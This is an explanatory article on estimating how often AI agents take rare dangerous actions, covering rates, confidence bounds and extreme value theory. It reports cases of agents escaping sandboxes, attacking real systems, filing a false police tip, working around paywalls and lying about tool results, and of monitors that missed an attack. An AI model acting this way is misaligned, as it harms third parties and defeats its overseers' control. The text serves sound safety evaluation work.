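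The risk from an attack also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's June card, reports a 0.41% attack success rate for attackers who adapted their methods and had 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that worked, and each attempt was independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would succeed at least once about 4% of the time in 10 attempts, 34% in 100 and 56% in 200. If instead attacks always worked in one scenario in 244 and never in the others, the rate would stay at 0.41% however many attempts the attacker made. Publishing the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would let readers tell which case is closer to the truth.

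Figures from monitoring come closest to real use. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports some kinds of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. For Mythos Preview, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports unauthorised transfers of data in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or fewer than one in 500,000. A hundred million completions could still include up to 200 such transfers. Like rates per step, rates per completion may be much lower than the rate per episode. If an episode has 100 completions, unwanted actions in 0.01% of completions could affect as many as 1% of episodes. The figures also leave out any actions the monitor didn't recognise.

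Cards also give an overall risk rating, which is not an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that the company had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. Six days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real computer systems, and it later raised the rating from very low to low. A handful of episodes changed the rating, though they would hardly have changed a mean over thousands of transcripts. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't recompute the rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest card, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". That seems a bit harsh, but the data alone do not determine the rating.

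### Mostly safe and completely safe

Averaging can also hide harm inside a single episode, if the evaluator gives credit for each check the agent passes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports a joint test that the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes published in 2026. Three unnamed large models each did 12 ordinary office tasks, such as booking a meeting or answering a customer. Nobody attacked the agents. The risk was that they would disclose private information while doing the tasks. In the meeting task, for example, the notes from the previous meeting included a reminder to consider suing the other company, and the agent had to send that company a summary that left the reminder out.

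Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran every task ten times per model, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model judged each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The table shows the results for the six tasks that the Korean institute designed.

| Model | Institute that ran the test | Safety criteria met | Runs that met every safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 86.9% | 46.4% |
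| A | Korea | 83.8% | 40.0% |
| B | Singapore | 92.7% | 60.0% |
| B | Korea | 91.2% | 52.9% |
| C | Singapore | 84.6% | 36.5% |
| C | Korea | 80.2% | 38.0% |

These agents mishandled private data in roughly half of their runs, although the third column alone might suggest they were fairly safe. Most of the gap arises because a run passes only if it meets every applicable criterion, just as a long episode succeeds only if every step is correct. In Singapore's runs, Model C met 84.6% of the applicable criteria and faced about 6.1 per run. If failures were independent, it would meet all of them in about 36% of runs (0.846^6.1), almost exactly the observed figure.

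The agreement is partly luck, because the failures were spread unevenly across tasks. An average over tasks would hide this. In one task, the agents had to write up security problems for a public page. They met at least 97.1% of the criteria for doing the job correctly, but only 10% of their runs were fully safe. On the Singapore institute's own six tasks, Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

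Baek and colleagues did not score an agent as safe on a criterion if it failed before reaching the risky step. If the agent never sent an email, they marked the question of what the email leaked as "not applicable" and left it out. This happened to 19.1% of Model C's safety criteria in Korea's runs of the Korean tasks, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. But Singapore's figures also leave out 17 runs that hit the step limit, even though an agent may well leak something before it runs out of steps.

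The stricter measure is clearly better for private data, because the six other checks that the agent passed don't help a customer whose details have leaked. But like any binary score, it ignores severity, and it worked here only because the leaks were common enough to show up in ten runs of a task.

### A sandbox with a way out

Evaluators can make a rare action common by building situations that encourage it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) does this for agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Siren gives the agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), describes the design in more detail. Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios.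 The bait may be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The instructions may tell the agent to search thoroughly or stress that the job is urgent, but they never ask or allow it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first so that an escape can't cause real harm.

Siren has three levels of outcome: an agent reaches outside the sandbox or tries to, it uses what it finds there, and it does so without a reasonable justification. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios and, by 杨's account, used what they found without justification in 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 used what it found without justification in 25.8%. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside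 a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Those figures lie between the other two sets, so they probably describe the middle level. Depending on the level, someone could quote an escape rate for Mythos 5.2 of about 1%, about 3% or well over 20%.

The denominator at every level is the number of scenarios. If the figures of 3.1% and 3.3% come from about 1,700 scenarios, they represent roughly 53 and 56 escapes. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, so the test does not show that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5. The drop from 39%, which would be more than 660 scenarios, is far too large to be due to chance.

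The 3.1% and 39% rates come from scenarios that all have a hole in the sandbox and a reason to go through it, so they don't measure how often agents would escape in real use. To estimate that, a developer would have to multiply each rate by the share of real sessions that offer such an opening, much as Yu and colleagues reweight failures by how often each type of request occurs. If one session in 10,000 did, a 3.1% rate would become about three escapes per million sessions, and a 39% rate about 39. Nobody knows the real share, and it depends on the agent because, as O’Rahilly and Kaviani point out, more capable models are better at finding ways out. Even with the right share, the estimate would be too high if product safeguards stopped some of the escapes, because Anthropic ran Siren without them.

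Small changes in the set-up greatly change the rate. When Anthropic added instructions that described the sandbox and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, the models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. 杨 reports that the newer models then did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. The same model therefore poses different risks when a company deploys it with a vague prompt than with a careful one. In a separate collection of case studies, Anthropic's researchers deliberately searched for scenarios in which agents fail, and Anthropic warns that the resulting rates are only rough.

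Siren is still a valuable test because it can show that a new model is much more or less inclined to leave a sandbox than the last one, and it gives engineers enough failures to compare remedies. However, they can't use it to predict how many escapes will happen next year.

### What Anthropic found in its records

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents across six runs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). All three occurred during exercises in which the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

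In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

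The number of episodes searched is a poor denominator for a failure rate unless every episode had some real chance of containing the event. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, despite including one more failure, because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which this kind of attack could hardly have happened. btw.media also objects to calculating a rate from the 141,006 runs, since they differed in model, task, date and configuration.

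When Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing roughly 30% of the time. The situation was therefore rare, an exercise with accidental internet access and no solution inside its intended limits, but Mythos 5's harmful behaviour in it was common. A few runs of a task with those conditions would have revealed the behaviour, whereas thousands of runs of ordinary tasks probably would not have.

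A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports this. The institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, and that those actions affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a mean, a worst case or a plain count would each have revealed the problem, once somebody had run the exercise and read the transcripts.

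### The October cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts a further set of cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier attacks.

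The case involving the sensitive form drew the most attention. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic found these cases in a review of its models' activity that it began in July. The agents were working on problems that required finding information online. An evaluation that scores only whether an agent finds the answer would count several of these workarounds as successes. The agent that got past a paywall, for example, did get the data. A safety score for the same episodes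 might have caught the workarounds, but only if someone had asked the judge about paywalls and police forms.

The October cases also show how much a search's results depend on its severity threshold. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that its scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar or worse severity. The false tip was a real action with a real recipient, but it doesn't contradict that statement because it fell below the threshold Anthropic was using at the time.

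### Did averages hide these actions?

There is no good evidence that averaging delayed the discovery of the six runs among 141,006, although an average could certainly have hidden them. Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it attributes this to never having run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Reporting the maximum instead of the mean would not have revealed misbehaviour in episodes missing from the evaluation set.

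Nobody had examined the existing episodes for this problem, and even if someone had, a judge model might have missed the worst one. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had firmly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors treated this as true and found no real harm.

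People can misjudge such an episode as well. In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the exercise. By September its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. They concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing, and the company now took the same actions more seriously. Any method that relies on the few highest scores is subject to this uncertainty, and with only seven runs, one reassessment can change the conclusions.

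Anthropic has since changed its monitoring and its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran monitors over recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of without compromising anything outside them. A binary score would record these near misses as zeros. Mowshowitz's commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card shows that the card now has a section on whether the model will publish harmful content to public package sites, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI.

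## What can be concluded when no dangerous action was observed?

A test in which an agent takes no dangerous action rules out high rates of such actions, but does not prove that the agent never takes them. Simple arithmetic gives the highest rate that remains plausible. Surgeons use the same arithmetic for complications that have not yet occurred in their patients. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it gives a better answer than simple counting.

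### The rule of three

Let p again be the probability that one episode contains the dangerous event. If n episodes are independent, they all pass with probability (1−p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the limit is the value that solves

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

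If an event has not occurred in n trials, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on its probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero and advised using it when there were more than 30 patients.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events in a million deployed episodes at that rate |
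|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true rate may well be zero. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one event occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7 at 95% confidence, so a single failure in 1,000 episodes raises the bound only from 0.3% to 0.47%.

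*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight public sets of harmful prompts for language models. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would have a 73.1% chance of passing it without a failure. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the chance must be below 5%, which takes at least 2,995 prompts. The largest of the eight sets has 2,100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets are that large.

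The judge must also detect the event. If it catches only a share s of dangerous episodes, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the bound. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that judges do miss real damage.

A published zero can be used to calculate a bound only if the company also gives the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. A "0%" published without a count may also be a small number rounded down.

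*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose 1,000 episodes contain none of ten kinds of dangerous action. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.3% for each kind, and adding the ten bounds gives 3%. But since no episode contained any of these actions, the rule also applies directly to the whole group, which gives a bound of 0.3% for all ten kinds together.

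### Repeats of the same tasks

Evaluators often get a large sample by running a few tasks many times. If 100 tasks are run 30 times each and none of the 3,000 episodes contains a dangerous action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%. That bound is correct for the average rate on those 100 tasks, even if some are riskier than others, provided the repeats of each task are independent. It is too low for the wider population of tasks users will bring, because the evaluator has tested only 100 of them.

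The usual correction depends on the within-task correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in scores that lies between tasks rather than between repeats of one task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, gives the standard formula. With m repeats per task, the variance of the mean is multiplied by 1 + (m−1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would carry about the same information. With 30 repeats per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 episodes count as about 194 and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

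A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining documents. But they measured whether answers were correct, and dangerous actions may cluster more or less than wrong answers do. When every harm score in a test is zero, there is no variation from which to calculate the correlation ρ, so the evaluator has to take a value from another source.

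The corrected bound is also approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of a mean, whereas the chance of seeing no failures depends on how the risk is spread over tasks. If each task either always fails or never does, the 29 extra repeats add no information and the bound is 3/100, or 3%. If every task has the same failure rate, the bound is 0.1%. With a correlation of 0.5 and rates that follow a beta distribution, a common choice for probabilities that vary, an exact calculation gives a bound of about 0.75%, half the corrected one. The upper bound from 3,000 such episodes is therefore between 0.1% and 3%, depending on how failures cluster.

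An evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more from new tasks than from more repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of observations per item cannot exceed 1/ρ. By this formula, each task in the example is worth at most two independent episodes, however often the evaluator repeats it. The same limit applies to repeated ratings from a judge model. On one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when results vary much more between tasks than between repeats of the same task, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten.

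Repeats of one task may not be independent either. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats every response to a repeated prompt as a separate trial, but notes that shared model state or server problems could make the estimated uncertainty too small. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly warn that statistical certificates for multi-step agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and that the certified figures can change substantially when those assumptions change.

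### What a prior adds

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian analysis uses what the evaluator knew before the test. It expresses this knowledge as a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was beforehand. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which carries about as much weight as having already seen a events in a + b episodes. After n episodes without an event, b becomes b + n, a stays the same, and the expected rate is a/(a + b + n).

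Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* how much prior knowledge can change the upper bound. In their example, an older injection for X-ray patients causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new injection, twelve times the known rate for the old one. If doctors initially expect the new injection to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky, their upper bound after the same 167 patients is 0.11%.

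Statisticians sometimes try to avoid this dependence with a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to add no information. Winkler and colleagues found that when there are no events, different noninformative priors give very different upper bounds, from 1.8% to almost zero for 167 patients. Similarly, after 1,000 agent episodes with no dangerous action, a uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives an upper bound of 0.3%, while the equally standard Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) gives 0.19%.

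An informative prior can overwhelm the test data. Suppose a developer's prior, based on older models, is equivalent to having seen one dangerous event in 100,000 episodes. After 1,000 clean episodes with a new model, the expected rate falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 101,000. The test has barely changed the published estimate, which still reflects almost entirely the older models. That may be reasonable if the new model is similar to them, but outsiders would like the test to establish whether it is.

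Winkler and colleagues prefer an informed prior to a deliberately cautious bound, because a high estimate is not always the cautious one. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder. The test's previous results, about 13,000 of them, had all been correct negatives. Using the rule of three to estimate the rate of false alarms gave a 1.8% chance that she was ill, while an informed prior gave 5.3%. People who run an agent monitor could make the same mistake if they assume a high rate of false alarms and then dismiss a real alarm.

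### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers reached the limits of this approach long before anyone tested AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

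They also tested a shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the line. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the rates would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs they examined, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the line stays straight far beyond the data.

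Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. With a flat prior on the failure rate, software that has run for a period t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further period t. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If the same formula is applied to episodes, 1,000 episodes without a dangerous action would give only about a 0.1% chance that the next million will also have none. They admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also asked what prior belief would justify more optimism. To conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that software has an even chance of lasting a million, one would need to have given it about a 46% chance before the test began.

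A company's good safety record with earlier products is only limited evidence that its next one will be safe. Under one formula, if all n previous products were safe and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next is safe is (n+1)/(n+2). For a company whose five previous models were all safe, that is 6/7, or about 86%.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. If an episode costs a dollar, the three million episodes needed for a bound of one in a million cost $3 million, which a large company can afford. But *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, which would cost $3 billion at the same price. Finding millions of tasks that are realistic and varied enough would probably be harder than paying for the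 runs.

The same paper reduces the number of runs by combining tests with mathematical proof. If a proof excludes failures for all but a fraction w of inputs, the total failure rate is w times the rate within that fraction. If w is one in a thousand, testers can show a total rate of one in a billion by showing a rate of one in a million on the remaining inputs, which takes about three million runs. Access controls could have a similar effect for agents. If an agent lacks permission to delete the production database in 999 of 1,000 episodes, testers need to test for that danger only in episodes where it has permission, provided the controls work.

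Developers may also multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, but this can underestimate the risk if the safeguards tend to fail together. If an agent attempts a dangerous action once in 10,000 episodes and a monitor misses one attempt in 100, the product is one in a million, and an evaluator can measure both rates with a feasible number of tests. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is at least as good at catching the agent's real attempts as it is at catching those in its test. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

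Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on a failure rate that cannot be proven. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms were necessary. The equivalent for an agent that can delete data is a backup it cannot access.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

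A developer learns little from even an enormous number of episodes without a dangerous action if the tasks are unlike real use. OpenAI has tried to solve this by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a user's conversation with an older model, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. A grader model then checks the answer for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, 11 involving harmful content or unhealthy interactions and nine involving misconduct such as lying about tool results. The share of answers with a given behaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will show it after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real answers to see whether the forecast was right.

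The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, some for replay and others to check the forecasts. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex. For the main test, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from GPT-5.2. They revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results used to check them. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 answers.

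| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software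 and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Across three releases, the replay forecasts correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes in harmful content of at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, got seven right. Compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, the forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average, partly because many rates had hardly changed. That assumption can be seriously misleading when a rate does change, as it would have been for lying about tools, whose rate more than tripled.

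Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests.

### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on files and websites that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tool results. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex and replaced GPT-5.4 with the then unreleased GPT-5.5.

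The simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool calls and results, and it had read-only access to some network services. To test realism, another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misconduct were also close to those in the real sessions.

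This is encouraging for ordinary work, but it does not test how well the simulator handles a rare dangerous action. Williams and colleagues note that the original record is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. An agent that suddenly attacks another system has probably taken such a path. Public data are also a poor substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Their errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents than for the others.

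### How rare a behaviour can replay detect?

More realistic inputs make a count more relevant, but the sample size still limits which rates a count of zero can rule out. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations, which follows from the rule of three. For behaviours with no events, Williams and colleagues calculate their forecasts with the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an event to the count. Zero events in 200,000 answers therefore give a forecast of one in 400,000, which depends only on the prior and the sample size.

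Finding a kind of misconduct nobody has thought to look for takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect a new behaviour if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they could rule out new kinds of misconduct only at rates of 0.00286% or more, about one in 35,000. If the audit could detect a single example of one known behaviour, finding none would give a bound of about one in 233,000 by the rule of three. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

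OpenAI puts the lowest rate its experiments can practically measure at one in 200,000 messages. The comparison with real use covers only more common behaviours, since the rarest of the 20 in GPT-5.4's traffic occurred about once in 45,000 answers. Both OpenAI and Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 9.5% chance of containing it. To estimate such a rate without running tens of millions of conversations, a developer needs information beyond a count of zero, such as how close the harmless episodes came to disaster.

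## How does extreme value theory estimate events worse than any observed?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest values of a quantity. Engineers use it to plan for events more severe than any in their records. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that must hold back every sea level of the next 100 years, when local records go back only ten. If no flood in those ten years was high enough to overtop the planned wall, counting such floods gives only an upper bound on the risk. But the records also include sea levels from many ordinary storms, and how quickly higher levels become rarer gives some indication of how often a much higher one will occur. Harm scores can serve the same purpose for an AI agent that has not yet caused a catastrophe, provided they measure how close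 each episode came to one.

### What graded scores add to a count of zero

Suppose two agents each complete 2,000 episodes, and a harm score above 10 counts as a catastrophe. The first agent's highest score is 3 and the second's is 9.2. The rule of three gives each agent the same upper bound of 0.15% on its catastrophe rate, because the rule uses only the number of episodes without a catastrophe. Most people would still worry more about the second agent, and with good reason if a score of 9.2 means that it wrote the command to delete a database and failed only because it lacked a password.

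We can also use the second agent's other high scores to estimate how often it would score above 10, which it has never been observed to do. Suppose that 100 of its episodes scored above 4, 37 above 5 and 14 above 6. Each further point cuts the number by about 63%. If that continued, about 0.25 episodes in every 2,000 would score above 10, or one in 8,000. This estimate holds only if the number keeps falling by the same proportion, and extreme value theory is largely about how such a pattern can continue.

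Extreme value methods can't be fitted to yes-or-no scores, because near misses all score 0 and catastrophes all score 1, which leaves no pattern to extend. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on pass or fail results, so evaluators would have to rescore those episodes on a graded scale before they could use these methods.

Ordinary scores would determine the estimate for rare ones if an evaluator took the simpler approach of fitting a familiar curve, such as the normal distribution, to all 2,000 scores and reading off the chance of passing 10, because ordinary scores are by far the most numerous. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The estimated chance of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million with a normal curve, but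 about 1,000 times higher for the same data with a generalized Pareto curve, the kind used in extreme value theory. An evaluator therefore needs a reason to prefer one curve for the tail, and two theorems provide one.

### The theorem on maxima

Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. If n scores are independent and all follow this distribution, the highest is at most x with probability F(x)^n. This formula is exact but of little direct use, because nobody knows F in the tail, and raising an estimate of F to a large power magnifies any error.

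As n grows, the highest score simply moves towards the upper end of the distribution. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, explain that the result becomes interesting after rescaling. For each n, subtract one suitable constant from the highest score and divide by another, so that the rescaled maximum neither runs away nor shrinks to a point. Fisher and Tippett stated in 1928, and Gnedenko later proved more rigorously, that if the rescaled maximum settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution must be one of three types:

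- the Gumbel type, for tails that fall off exponentially;
- the Fréchet type, for tails that fall off more slowly, as a power of the score;
- the Weibull type, for tails that end at a definite upper limit.

Coles compares this to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the values. The exponential distribution, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x), is an easy case to check. The constant to subtract is log n, the natural logarithm of n. The probability that the maximum is at most log n + z is (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution. The highest score is therefore typically around 6.9 in 1,000 episodes and around 13.8 in a million, with about the same spread.

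The theorem requires that all the scores come from the same distribution, that they be independent, and that the limit exist. According to Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, all common continuous distributions satisfy the last condition. Some distributions of whole numbers, such as the Poisson distribution, do not.

Early users of the theorem picked one of the three types and treated that choice as certain. Modern analysts combine the types in one formula with a shape parameter, ξ (xi), which is zero for the Gumbel type, positive for the Fréchet type and negative for the Weibull type. They estimate ξ from the data, and the uncertainty in that estimate shows how well the data identify the type.

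An evaluator could apply this theorem directly by dividing 2,000 episodes into 20 blocks of 100 and fitting the formula to the highest score from each block. This wastes data, because if the four worst episodes fell in the same block, three would be discarded, while a block of harmless episodes would still contribute its highest score.

### The theorem on exceedances

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, avoids this waste by using every score above a high threshold u. The exceedance, y, is the amount by which a score passes u. If u is high enough, the exceedances approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution, for which the probability that a score above u passes it by more than y is

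(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) is a scale parameter, which stretches or compresses the curve and depends on the threshold. The shape ξ is the same as in the theorem on maxima, and when it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Smith and Weissman report that Pickands proved that exceedances have this limit exactly when maxima have the limit in that theorem.

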